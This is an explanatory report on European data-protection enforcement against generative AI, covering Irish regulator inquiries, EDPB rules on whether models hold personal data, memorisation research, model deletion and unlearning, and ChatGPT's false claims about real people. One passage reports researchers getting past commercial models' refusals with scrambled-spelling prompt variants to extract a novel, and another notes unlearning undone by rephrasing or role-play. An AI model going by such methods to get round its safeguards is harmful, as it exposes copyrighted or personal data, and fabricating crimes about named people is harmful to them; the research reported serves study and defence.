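
noyb was not satisfied and filed complaints in nine EU countries, arguing that X needed its users' consent. It said the DPC once again seemed unwilling to enforce the GDPR fully, according to heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations*.

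### The inquiries into Grok and PaLM 2

The court case had not led to a formal inquiry, but in April 2025 the DPC opened one to determine whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The inquiry also covers transparency and purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. That rule could be a problem for X, because people posted on a social network, in many cases years before Grok existed, and X then used their posts to build a different product.

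By the end of 2025, X had answered several rounds of questions and the DPC was still gathering information. The DPC must then prepare a draft decision and send it to the other authorities, so the inquiry will probably not end soon. In February 2026, the DPC opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok.

The inquiry into Google is older and narrower. On 12 September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that it was examining whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, a language model. If the DPC finds that Google should have assessed the risks and didn't, it can fine the company without deciding whether the training was lawful. Google said it would work constructively with the DPC.

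Google's chatbot ran on PaLM 2 only briefly, and Google had already replaced it there with its Gemini models when the inquiry began (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The DPC did not list the PaLM 2 inquiry among the large cross-border inquiries that reached a key stage in 2025, and no outcome is known. A finding could still affect how developers document their next models, but it will come too late to change anything for PaLM 2.

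### LinkedIn, ChatGPT Agent and Etsy

Most of the DPC's AI work does not involve the courts. Its annual report describes several products that the DPC reviewed before they launched in 2025.

| Product | First contact | Launch or start of training | Main changes after the DPC's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's own generative models, trained on members' data | March 2025 | Planned for early November 2025 | Fewer types of data and a shorter period; better exclusion of under-18s; filters for sensitive pages and groups, including trade union content; clearer notices |
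| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flight prices or book a table | February 2025 | July 2025 | Clearer safety and privacy information; a notice telling users to monitor what the agent does |
| Etsy's customer support chatbot | March 2025 | September 2025 | A link to a help page on the opening screen; retention periods added to the privacy policy |

LinkedIn made the most substantial changes, because it gave up some of the data it had wanted. Etsy's changes were a link and a few lines of text, which is probably about right for a chatbot that answers questions from a shop's help pages.

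ChatGPT Agent is a harder case. The DPC read OpenAI's paperwork and also had the company demonstrate how the system worked behind the scenes, including its guardrails. Nearly all the changes it then obtained were to what OpenAI told users. A notice that asks people to supervise an agent puts much of the responsibility on them, but people use agents largely to avoid supervising a task.

In its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said that LinkedIn's measures had addressed its concerns well enough to make further intervention unnecessary "at present", but that it had not approved the training or found it compliant. LinkedIn had to report on its safeguards within five months of starting the training.

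### The DPC's account of its own work

In September 2026 the DPC published a review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, when it dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and DeepSeek. Some of the products, such as recommender systems and facial recognition, did not involve generative AI. The numbers grew quickly. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, reported that Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, said in May 2026 that AI accounted for 25% of the authority's engagement with companies and that 79% of this concerned generative AI. Generative AI therefore accounted for about a fifth of the authority's total engagement with companies.

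Poor transparency was the most common fault, found in 72% of the supervision staff's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). These decisions are the outcomes of reviews, not formal decisions under the GDPR. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as the risk that fraudsters who learn how a detection system works might evade it. The DPC told companies in general that explaining things afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand. Its other main concern was how companies justified training on the basis of legitimate interests.

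The Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) review, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes this supervision as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from formal inquiries. Companies present their plans early, and the DPC tries to influence the design before anyone's data are at risk. The DPC often makes the first contact. In 2025 it initiated 200 of its 352 engagements with multinational technology companies, figures that cover all subjects, not only AI.

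Most of the AI engagements ended with recommendations. The DPC concluded that early contact with the regulator is the most effective route to responsible innovation, and that innovation and strict data protection are compatible. Because the DPC was judging its own method, a favourable conclusion was to be expected. The number of products and recommendations shows how much the DPC does, but judging how well its method works would require knowing how much less personal data ended up in models as a result.

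### Private messages and AI agents

The Data Protection Commission's latest intervention, on AI agents, is its most impressive on paper. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents extracted from private messages, and have now committed not to. An agent with access to someone's email can read years of private correspondence, including messages from friends, patients or colleagues who did not install the agent and probably don't know it exists.

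This goes further than anything the DPC obtained from Meta in 2025, because the companies gave up a whole source of training data. The DPC also stated that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". It has never taken such a clear position on training on public posts.

An opt-out would have been of little use here because only the owner of an inbox could switch off training. The people who wrote to that inbox have no setting to change, and some may have no account with the company. Of the DPC's usual remedies, only stopping the training altogether protects them.

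The DPC did not name the companies, so someone who connects an agent to their email can't tell from the statement whether its maker made the commitment, never had such plans, or hasn't spoken to the DPC. Several companies have promised not to train on special category data, and the DPC is still negotiating with others. The statement covers only training, so it doesn't address what an agent may do with other people's messages while it is working.

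### What negotiation can and cannot do

The best argument for the DPC's approach is that its formal powers can be slow and companies challenge their use in court. In April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of users' data to China and ordered it to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok appealed, said that obeying would cost it billions of dollars, and in November persuaded the High Court to put the orders on hold until the appeal is decided. In the meantime, users got some additional information about the transfers. Another case goes back to 2018, when someone asked Meta for a copy of their data. The DPC did not produce a preliminary draft decision until October 2025, and within two months Meta was challenging the draft in court.

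By early 2026, companies had paid only about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines that the DPC had imposed since 2018, RTÉ reported. By comparison, Meta's eleven-month pause, which the DPC obtained with a few meetings and letters and no litigation, looks like a good result. If the DPC had started a full inquiry into Meta in June 2024 and let the training go ahead in the meantime, it might well still be waiting for Meta's final arguments.

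Timing matters even more for AI than for most products because a company can't easily remove a person's posts from a trained model, whereas it can correct a privacy notice at any point. Changes that a regulator secures before training starts can keep those posts out of the model, which a much larger fine three years later would not do.

Negotiation also has real weaknesses. It leaves the main legal question open, so companies can go on for years without knowing whether they may train on public posts. Christakis makes a similar point, distinguishing engagement that improves particular practices from enforcement that sets a precedent. The Cologne case suggests a further problem, because the court treated the DPC's decision to let Meta's plan proceed after reviewing it as a point in Meta's favour. The DPC insists that engagement gives no organisation "carte blanche or advance approval", in words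 quoted by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, but it cannot control how others interpret its restraint. When the DPC decides that it has no need to intervene for now, users who disagree also have no formal decision to challenge.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies have promised. In August 2025, Meta sent the DPC a follow-up report on a different tool, which uses facial recognition to detect scam advertisements featuring celebrities. The DPC shared the report with other European authorities, but the only detail of its contents it made public was that Meta had received positive feedback from a number of public figures. If the DPC handles the report on Meta's AI training the same way, nobody outside the authorities will be able to judge whether de-identification worked. The DPC could publish such reports with the trade secrets removed, which would slow it down very little.

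The company's willingness to cooperate also matters. Meta, LinkedIn and OpenAI all wanted to launch something in Europe and had reason to keep their lead authority on their side. X had already begun to use posts, and the DPC's requests had no effect until it went to court. The DPC applied to the High Court three months after X began. The application worked very quickly, which suggests that the DPC could use section 134 more readily.

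noyb's charge that the DPC is unwilling to enforce the law has some support in the DPC's own litigation. After noyb complained about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the EDPB told the DPC to investigate how the three services used special category data. The DPC sued the board, arguing that it had no power to demand a new investigation, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025. Still, the DPC has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines ever, so it is plainly not afraid of large companies. A fairer criticism is that it has been reluctant to rule on AI training in particular, where a ruling would affect nearly every company it supervises.

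The Grok inquiry is the DPC's best opportunity to issue a reasoned decision on AI training. X's posts were public, X relied on legitimate interests, and it switched data sharing on by default and added an opt-out setting only later. Meta and LinkedIn would learn a good deal about their own training from a decision on those facts, whichever way it went. X would almost certainly appeal, and judging by the DPC's recent experience, the appeal could take years. In the meantime, the DPC would have to keep negotiating with every other company.

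## Whether an unlawfully trained model can be restricted or deleted

A European data protection authority can probably order a company to delete an AI model it trained unlawfully, but none appears to have done this to a generative model. The European Data Protection Board described this power in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made several companies destroy models or algorithms, though apparently never a large language model.

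A developer can delete its training data and still keep the model trained on that data, as X's undertaking to the Irish High Court allowed it to do. Whether the GDPR also applies to the model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about that.

### When a model counts as anonymous

During Meta's pause in training, Ireland's DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not always do so.

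A model consists mainly of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model reproduces patterns in its data. The EDPB reasons that information about people may remain "absorbed" in these numbers, although nobody could look up a person's record among them. It considers a model anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person whose data the developer used:

- someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model;
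- someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, an authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it, including the cost of those means and the technology available. A model might count as anonymous when only a few employees can query it, but no longer qualify once anyone can download it.

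Some models cannot be considered anonymous because of their purpose. The EDPB's examples are a voice generator trained on recordings of one person to imitate them, and a model designed to answer questions about particular people in its training data.

Other developers have to prove their case to the authority, which can examine how they chose their sources, what personal data they filtered out, and whether they used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence. The authority can also check how well the model withstood attempts to extract data, although passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tried. An authority that finds the documentation unconvincing may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

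This standard is demanding for a model trained on much of the web, because the risk must be insignificant for each person, not just on average. That includes someone whose phone number appeared on hundreds of pages.

The EDPB has addressed models again in its Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) explains that the guidelines treat a model as aggregated data from which someone can draw inferences about a person. An inference counts only if it could affect the person's rights or interests and depends on the data in question, not on general knowledge. A model therefore reveals nothing about a particular smoker by linking smoking to lung cancer, but it does reveal something about a named patient if it completes their diagnosis from a leaked medical file.

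### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Five months before the opinion, the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached a very different conclusion. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that no large language model stores personal data.

The argument starts with tokens, the short pieces into which a language model splits text. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, the model learns how likely one token is to follow another in a given context, such as "ller" after "Mü". In another context, "Mü" might begin *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The model does not store the full name. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data when they lead to a particular person, but a fragment like "ller" does not identify anyone.

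Hamburg also discounted experiments in which researchers had extracted personal details from models. It argued that a match with the training data might be a coincidence, and that a deliberate attack takes expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results. Such an attack might also be illegal in Germany, and under the Court of Justice's case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. One research team had put the cost of its queries at $200, but Hamburg objected that this left out the researchers' time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

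If the Hamburg data protection authority is right, a company can store a language model without processing personal data. People could demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. A company that uses someone else's unlawfully trained model would not be responsible for the training, though the developer would still have to train lawfully. Denmark's authority took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

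The argument about tokens is unconvincing because computers store all text as numbers, and a single letter in a medical file doesn't identify anyone either. The deciding factor is whether someone can get the information back out. The EDPB similarly writes that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. Baden-Württemberg's authority also accepts that numerically coded data can identify someone, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Ruschemeier argues that merely storing a model counts as processing if the developer has not made it anonymous.

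Hamburg's argument about effort is better because it can be tested. If extracting personal data from a model is impractical, the model may pass the EDPB's test too. The EDPB's opinion told authorities to examine each model, which makes the technical evidence important. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the opinion to imply that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data, which goes further than the EDPB did.

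### How much training text models reproduce

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that passage and not only general patterns of language. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Models are most likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and larger models memorise more.

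For personal data, the results depend heavily on how researchers prompt the model. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of older open models. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model they tested completed 13.6% of the items exactly, including almost 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest completed 2.7% of all items.

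Some of those completions may have been guesses. If the preceding text gives a name and an employer, a model can often work out the email address without having memorised it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 32 languages on older multilingual models. The largest model completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers, but almost none once prompts that already contained much of the answer were excluded. Subramani and colleagues did not control for these clues, so their 13.6% probably overstates memorisation. But the two studies used different models and different data, so the near-zero result may not hold for every model.

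In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four commercial models to continue the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and then to keep going (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Two models complied immediately. The other two refused until the researchers had tried many versions of the instruction with scrambled spelling and capitalization.

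| Model | Altered prompts needed | Share of the book reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The developers have since released newer models. Even in 2025, most of the team's experiments with other books still in copyright recovered 10% of the text or less. Long passages of a famous novel appear on many websites, unlike most people's addresses. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a model reveals a private person's details, but it shows that a commercial model can hold a very long text and that its safeguards may not prevent extraction.

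Ordinary use is less likely to expose training text than a targeted attack. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared everyday sentences with targeted prompts on three open models. With everyday sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 copied at least 50 tokens of training text. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, between 14 and 52 in 10,000 did. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as under a targeted attack, but most of it was software licences, code and templates.

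A model can also memorise a passage that no one could extract in practice. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how readily models generate text from their training data and similar text outside their training data. For passages of only ten tokens from Wikipedia, one model reproduced the unseen text about 24% as often as the training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent hits were false positives. For longer passages from books, the method could detect memorisation even when the model had only around a one in 10²⁷ chance of producing the passage. At a billion attempts a second, extracting such a passage would take about 30 billion years on average.

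Nobody is "reasonably likely" to extract such a passage by prompting, so memorisation alone should not make a model personal data under the EDPB's test. The evidence contradicts Hamburg's claim that no model stores any personal data, but it does not show that every model exposes everyone in its training set. It therefore supports examining each model separately.

### What *EDPS v SRB* changes

The Court of Justice clarified the definition of personal data in September 2025, in a case unrelated to AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the means of matching codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not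 told the shareholders and creditors about sharing comments with Deloitte.

The court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments were personal data for Deloitte only if it had means reasonably likely to identify the people who wrote them. The SRB could identify those people, so the comments were personal data for the SRB, and it had to tell them that Deloitte was a recipient even if Deloitte could not identify them.

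By the same reasoning, a model could be personal data for its developer but not for a customer. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), a Swiss law firm's analysis, had already proposed assessing language models from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and can see the output. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices, with fixed prompts and no access to the weights, may have no realistic way to obtain anyone's details from the training data. The developer, by contrast, has the weights and perhaps the original dataset.

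For now, the ruling mainly helps companies that use other people's models in limited ways. It helps developers less, because the court also accepted that data can become personal when their holder makes them available to someone who can identify the people concerned. A developer that publishes its model therefore can't rely on being unable to identify anyone from it. The European Commission has proposed writing a narrower definition of personal data into the GDPR.

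### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A German court has held, in a copyright case, that a language model can contain a text. On 11 November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German music rights society, which had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Ahmed and colleagues report that the court found that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and those memorised in the model could be infringing copies. OpenAI appealed. In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, Preiss and Hersey (2025) expected the appeal to centre on whether memorisation counts as reproduction.

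Scholars disagree about this too. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) predicts that under copyright law, a model will probably count as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, which is close to the EDPB's approach. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) cites an objection that copyright protects creative expression, so what the weights physically contain is the wrong question.

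The Munich ruling undermines Hamburg's argument about tokens, because lyrics also enter a model as fragments. But it doesn't settle the privacy question. Copyright protects a song's wording, while data protection law covers a fact about a person however the model phrases it. Data protection law applies only if the person is identifiable, though, and a phone number from one web page is much harder to extract than a chorus copied on thousands of sites.

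### When training can rely on legitimate interests

A model that contains personal data is not necessarily unlawful, because its developer may have had a valid legal basis for the training, usually legitimate interests. The opinion applies the usual three-step test for legitimate interests to AI, and adds some detail on what can affect the balance between the developer's interests and people's rights.

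Using financial or location data weighs more heavily against the developer than using most other ordinary personal data. Indiscriminate scraping also weighs against the developer. Benefits to the people whose data is used can count in its favour. Publishing a privacy notice helps, but a notice alone does not mean that people expect their data to be used for training.

Besides an advance opt-out, the extra safeguards that the EDPB suggests include:

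- replacing names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones;
- leaving some time between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can object;
- avoiding websites that object to scraping;
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data, so that the developer can try to remove them.

For example, a company might train a support chatbot on old customer emails. Its case would be much stronger if it replaced the customers' names, announced the plan two months ahead and excluded anyone who objected than if it copied the whole archive without telling anyone.

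The EDPB did not say how many safeguards are enough, and it left special category data out of its analysis. A German digital industry association complained that the opinion created more legal uncertainty, according to heise online's *EU data protection directive on AI*. The privacy group noyb summarised the opinion as "if you comply with the law, everything is fine", and added that it knew of no big AI company that did. Both complaints are fair, though an opinion meant to cover every kind of model was bound to be general.

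### What unlawful training means for later use

The DPC also asked what happens if the training turns out to have been unlawful. The EDPB answered with three scenarios.

In the simplest case, the company that trained the model also uses it, and the model still contains personal data. Suppose a bookshop trains a recommendation chatbot on customers' letters without a legal basis and puts it on its website. If an authority orders the shop to erase the data from those letters, the shop can't keep processing that data through the chatbot. Even without such an order, the unlawful training counts against the shop if it relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for running the chatbot.

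The model may instead pass to another company. Under the EDPB's approach, a travel agency that licenses a chatbot has to make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. The agency should consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data. Under Hamburg's approach, the agency would not have to answer for the developer's violation. The EDPB does not hold the agency responsible for the training either, but the agency can't ignore what it knows or should have found out.

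In the last scenario, a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it. For example, a spam filter might learn from private emails without retaining anything about the people who wrote them. If the developer can prove this, the GDPR does not apply to running the filter, and the earlier violation does not make its later use unlawful, though the authority can still act against the training. This gives developers a good reason to anonymise their models, but it may let them profit from data they had no right to use.

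For any violation, the EDPB lists responses of increasing severity. An authority can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided this is proportionate. An authority can order erasure without a request from anyone whose data are in the model.

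Authorities must take the utmost account of the opinion, but it does not bind a court. A company could still argue that Article 58 does not cover whole models, especially if it could show that its model was anonymous.

### The US model deletion orders

The FTC enforces consumer protection and children's privacy law, which lets it avoid the question of whether a model contains personal data. In at least three cases, it has taken the position that companies should not be allowed to keep models built from wrongly obtained data.

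| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo storage app misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data from users who had not consented, and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos |
| WW International and Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data they had collected unlawfully and any models or algorithms built with them |
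| Rite Aid (2023) | Its pharmacies' facial recognition system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters | Photos and videos from the system, and data, models and algorithms derived from them |

WW and Kurbo also paid $1.5 million, and Rite Aid could not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and then had to confirm this in a sworn statement under penalty of perjury. The threat of prosecution makes such a statement more credible, but the statement is still weaker evidence than an inspector's search of the company's servers for backup copies.

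All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have ordered deletion without their consent. Their models were also specialised tools. Deleting a large language model would affect every business that has built a product on it, and its developer would have much more reason to contest the order.

### Filters, retraining and unlearning

Instead of ordering deletion, an authority can require the company to change the model or what it shows users. The easiest change is an output filter, a program that checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks, for example, a particular person's address. OpenAI told the Garante that it uses a similar block when it cannot correct a false statement. A filter works immediately, but the information stays in the model. The EDPB notes that such measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the weights. Their effect can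 also vary between models. In the book experiment, GPT-4.1 stopped after one chapter, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be made to continue almost to the end.

Retraining from scratch without the unlawful data is the most reliable remedy. It may take hours for a small model, but it is expensive for a large one. Stanford University's 2024 *AI Index* estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. These estimates for the two 2023 models exclude salaries and failed experiments.

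Retraining also requires the company to know which data to leave out. That is feasible if the violation concerns one app's conversations. But if the company had no legal basis for any of the personal data it scraped from the web, it would need a very different dataset.

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this expense. The developer adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This is difficult because a model need not hold a person's data as a separate record that someone could find and erase, as *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) explains.

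Unlearning often suppresses information without removing it. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard tests and still reveal the "forgotten" material when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. Further training can also bring the material back. In one kind of test, researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and check whether the others return. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites 2024 results in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88%.

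Newer tests had similar results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) used questions about hazardous knowledge. Two unlearning methods had reduced one model's accuracy almost to the level of guessing, but further training raised it by 28 and 27 percentage points. Across the models tested, the methods that had looked best before the further training tended to lose the most from it. A third method had damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26%, and further training raised that to 55%.

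The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists relearning better than the older methods it was compared with, though not as well as retraining. But these tests mostly used small models and artificial or hazardous facts, so they provide little evidence about removing one real person's information from a leading commercial model.

Unlearning may still be good enough for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, because users cannot retrain it unless the developer lets them, and a filter can catch some of what remains. An authority should ask for tests with reworded questions, not only the developer's standard results. It could also order the developer to leave the data out of its next model and retire the current one by a fixed date. Large developers replace their models often, so this would cost much less than an extra training run.

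### When the weights are public

These remedies are much weaker once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can then download them, run the model without the developer's filters and train it further. Relearning matters most in this case, because users can try to undo the unlearning themselves.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) shows that someone can reconstruct a highly memorised book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, starting with a single prompt. People were still downloading the model when the study appeared. Meta could remove it from its own pages but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

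An authority could order the developer to stop using and distributing the model and to publish a corrected version. It might also make the developer notify the companies it has supplied, since Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Hosting sites might also remove their copies. Businesses that kept using the old version would each be responsible for their own processing, but the authority would have to find them first. The GDPR does not apply to people who use a model for purely personal purposes.

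Such an order could still reduce new downloads and keep the model out of large commercial products, but it couldn't make the model disappear. An open model should therefore be checked for personal data before its release, while a single company still has the only copies.

### Whether deletion is proportionate

Supporters of deletion can point out that a fine lets the company keep the model it trained unlawfully. If the model earns more than the fine, the company still profits from breaking the law. Deletion removes that advantage and would deter other developers. The weakness of unlearning strengthens the case, because an order to remove someone's data from a model may achieve little if the company can't carry it out.

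The argument against deleting a model is that deletion destroys far more than the unlawful part. One person's data may be a tiny fraction of what the model learned from, and millions of people who did nothing wrong may rely on the model. The EDPB tells authorities to weigh the risk to individuals, the gravity of the violation, the amount of personal data and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. Authorities can also consider remedies such as retraining.

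On these criteria, deletion is easy to justify for a model built to imitate one person's voice without permission, because the model has no other purpose and costs little to replace. Deletion is also fairly easy to justify for a chatbot that its maker adapted using sensitive conversations, if the maker kept the version from before the adaptation and so can go back to it.

Deletion of a general-purpose model is much harder to justify. An authority would have to show that filters, unlearning and a deadline for replacing the model were not enough, and defend that conclusion in court against a company with a great deal to lose. The cost to the developer should not be decisive, though, because the largest developers could then avoid deletion by spending more on training.

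No European authority appears to have tested these remedies on a generative model. The Garante fined OpenAI and Luka without ordering either to delete a model, and the DPC has still not decided whether X trained Grok lawfully. If it finds the training unlawful, it will have to choose between these remedies for models that X's sister company has already trained.

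## Harmful outputs about real people: ChatGPT's false statements and Grok's images

Data protection law also covers what a generative AI system produces about real people. Since 2023 several people have complained to European authorities about false statements from ChatGPT, including one that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his sons. The authorities have published no decision on the best-known complaints. At the end of 2025 X users began telling Grok to undress people in photographs, and by one estimate Grok produced three million sexualised images in eleven days. X and its sister company xAI had restricted the tool by mid-January 2026, before any privacy authority opened a formal case about the images. Canada's privacy commissioner found against both companies in June, while the Irish and British privacy authorities have announced no outcome.

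### Three complaints about false statements

Under Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, personal data must be accurate, and companies must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 lets the person concerned demand a correction. A bank with the wrong birthday for a customer can comply by changing one database entry. ChatGPT has no such entry, so it's much less clear what OpenAI has to do.

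In August 2023, Lukasz Olejnik's lawyer, Gawroński (2023), filed the Polish complaint *Skarga na niezgodne z prawem przetwarzanie danych osobowych* against OpenAI's US company. The Polish authority was investigating by September, when its president said the case concerned many provisions of data protection law, according to *Poland investigates ChatGPT after alleged data privacy breach* (Dissent, 2023). *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (Newman, 2025) reported in May 2025 that a decision was weeks away, but the authority had still not issued one ten months later.

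In April 2024 noyb complained in Austria on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune that he was the public figure (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). OpenAI had told Schrems that it could not prevent the error and did not disclose where the false date came from. The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement. OpenAI then sent Schrems a fuller reply, which noyb still considered incomplete, and in September the authority concluded that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that Ireland's DPC passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and that it was still pending nineteen months after filing.

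In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no public role. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and the complaint quotes the answer (noyb, 2025). In ChatGPT's false account, two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim, and he was sentenced to 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder their brother. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But Trondheim is his home town, he does have three sons, and the age gap in the answer was close to the real gap between two of them. When Holmen complained to OpenAI, it sent a standard reply.

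noyb tried to keep this case in Norway, where the GDPR also applies. It complained only about OpenAI's US company and argued that the Dublin office, for which it found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly did sales and had no real say over the model. That did not work. The DPC had become the lead authority by June 2025, as noyb recorded, and it was still handling the complaint in October 2026, according to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

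The DPC therefore has the Austrian and Norwegian complaints as well as the accuracy charge that the Garante sent it. If the Polish authority ruled alone, OpenAI could raise the objection that overturned the Italian fine, and on this charge even the Garante would agree with OpenAI. This may explain why the Polish authority never issued a decision.

### Why blocking is easier than correcting

If a model's training data give someone's birthday many times, the right date is usually the most likely continuation of a sentence about it. If the data rarely mention it, the model can still produce a plausible date, with nothing to distinguish it from a well-supported one. In Holmen's case, there was probably no false source to correct.

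To correct such an answer in the model, OpenAI has to adjust numbers that also affect many other answers, then check that the right information appears however someone phrases the question. Blocking the answer only requires an output filter. According to Global Relay, the EDPB's taskforce observed that OpenAI steers people towards erasure when correction is technically too difficult. CPO Magazine reported that noyb objected in the Austrian case that OpenAI would not correct what ChatGPT produced about people and would only filter or block requests connected with their names.

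How much blocking a name helps depends on the person. Strangers have no particular need to learn about Holmen from a chatbot, so a block would give him most of what he wants. Blocking Schrems's name would hide true information about a well-known campaigner along with the wrong birthday, and it would not give him the correction he has a right to under Article 16. A block could also affect other people with the same name.

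The Garante's conditions for ChatGPT's return in 2023 allowed OpenAI to erase data where correction was technically impossible. That was a sensible compromise for an emergency order, but it leaves open how hard OpenAI must try to correct data before erasing it. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer about Holmen and to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing Holmen's data and for a fine.

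Web search has made some corrections easier, because a chatbot that reads current pages before answering can give the right date without changing the model. noyb acknowledged that this had probably made the murder story less likely to recur, although the original conversation still existed. Search helps less when there is little to find about a person. In those cases, a better safeguard would be a chatbot that declines to attribute crimes to a named person unless it has found a source.

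### Whether a disclaimer is enough

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can be wrong, and its terms say that output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb treats this as an admission that OpenAI cannot comply with the accuracy principle. One of noyb's lawyers argued that a company can't spread false information and then add a small notice that it might all be untrue (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Norway OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*).

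The EDPB's taskforce took the preliminary view that warnings are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). No authority has yet applied this view in a decision. It is hard to reconcile with an argument a provider could make, that accuracy depends on what the data are for. On that argument, if the provider offers probable text and tells users to check it, a wrong answer is a known limitation of the product and not a false record.

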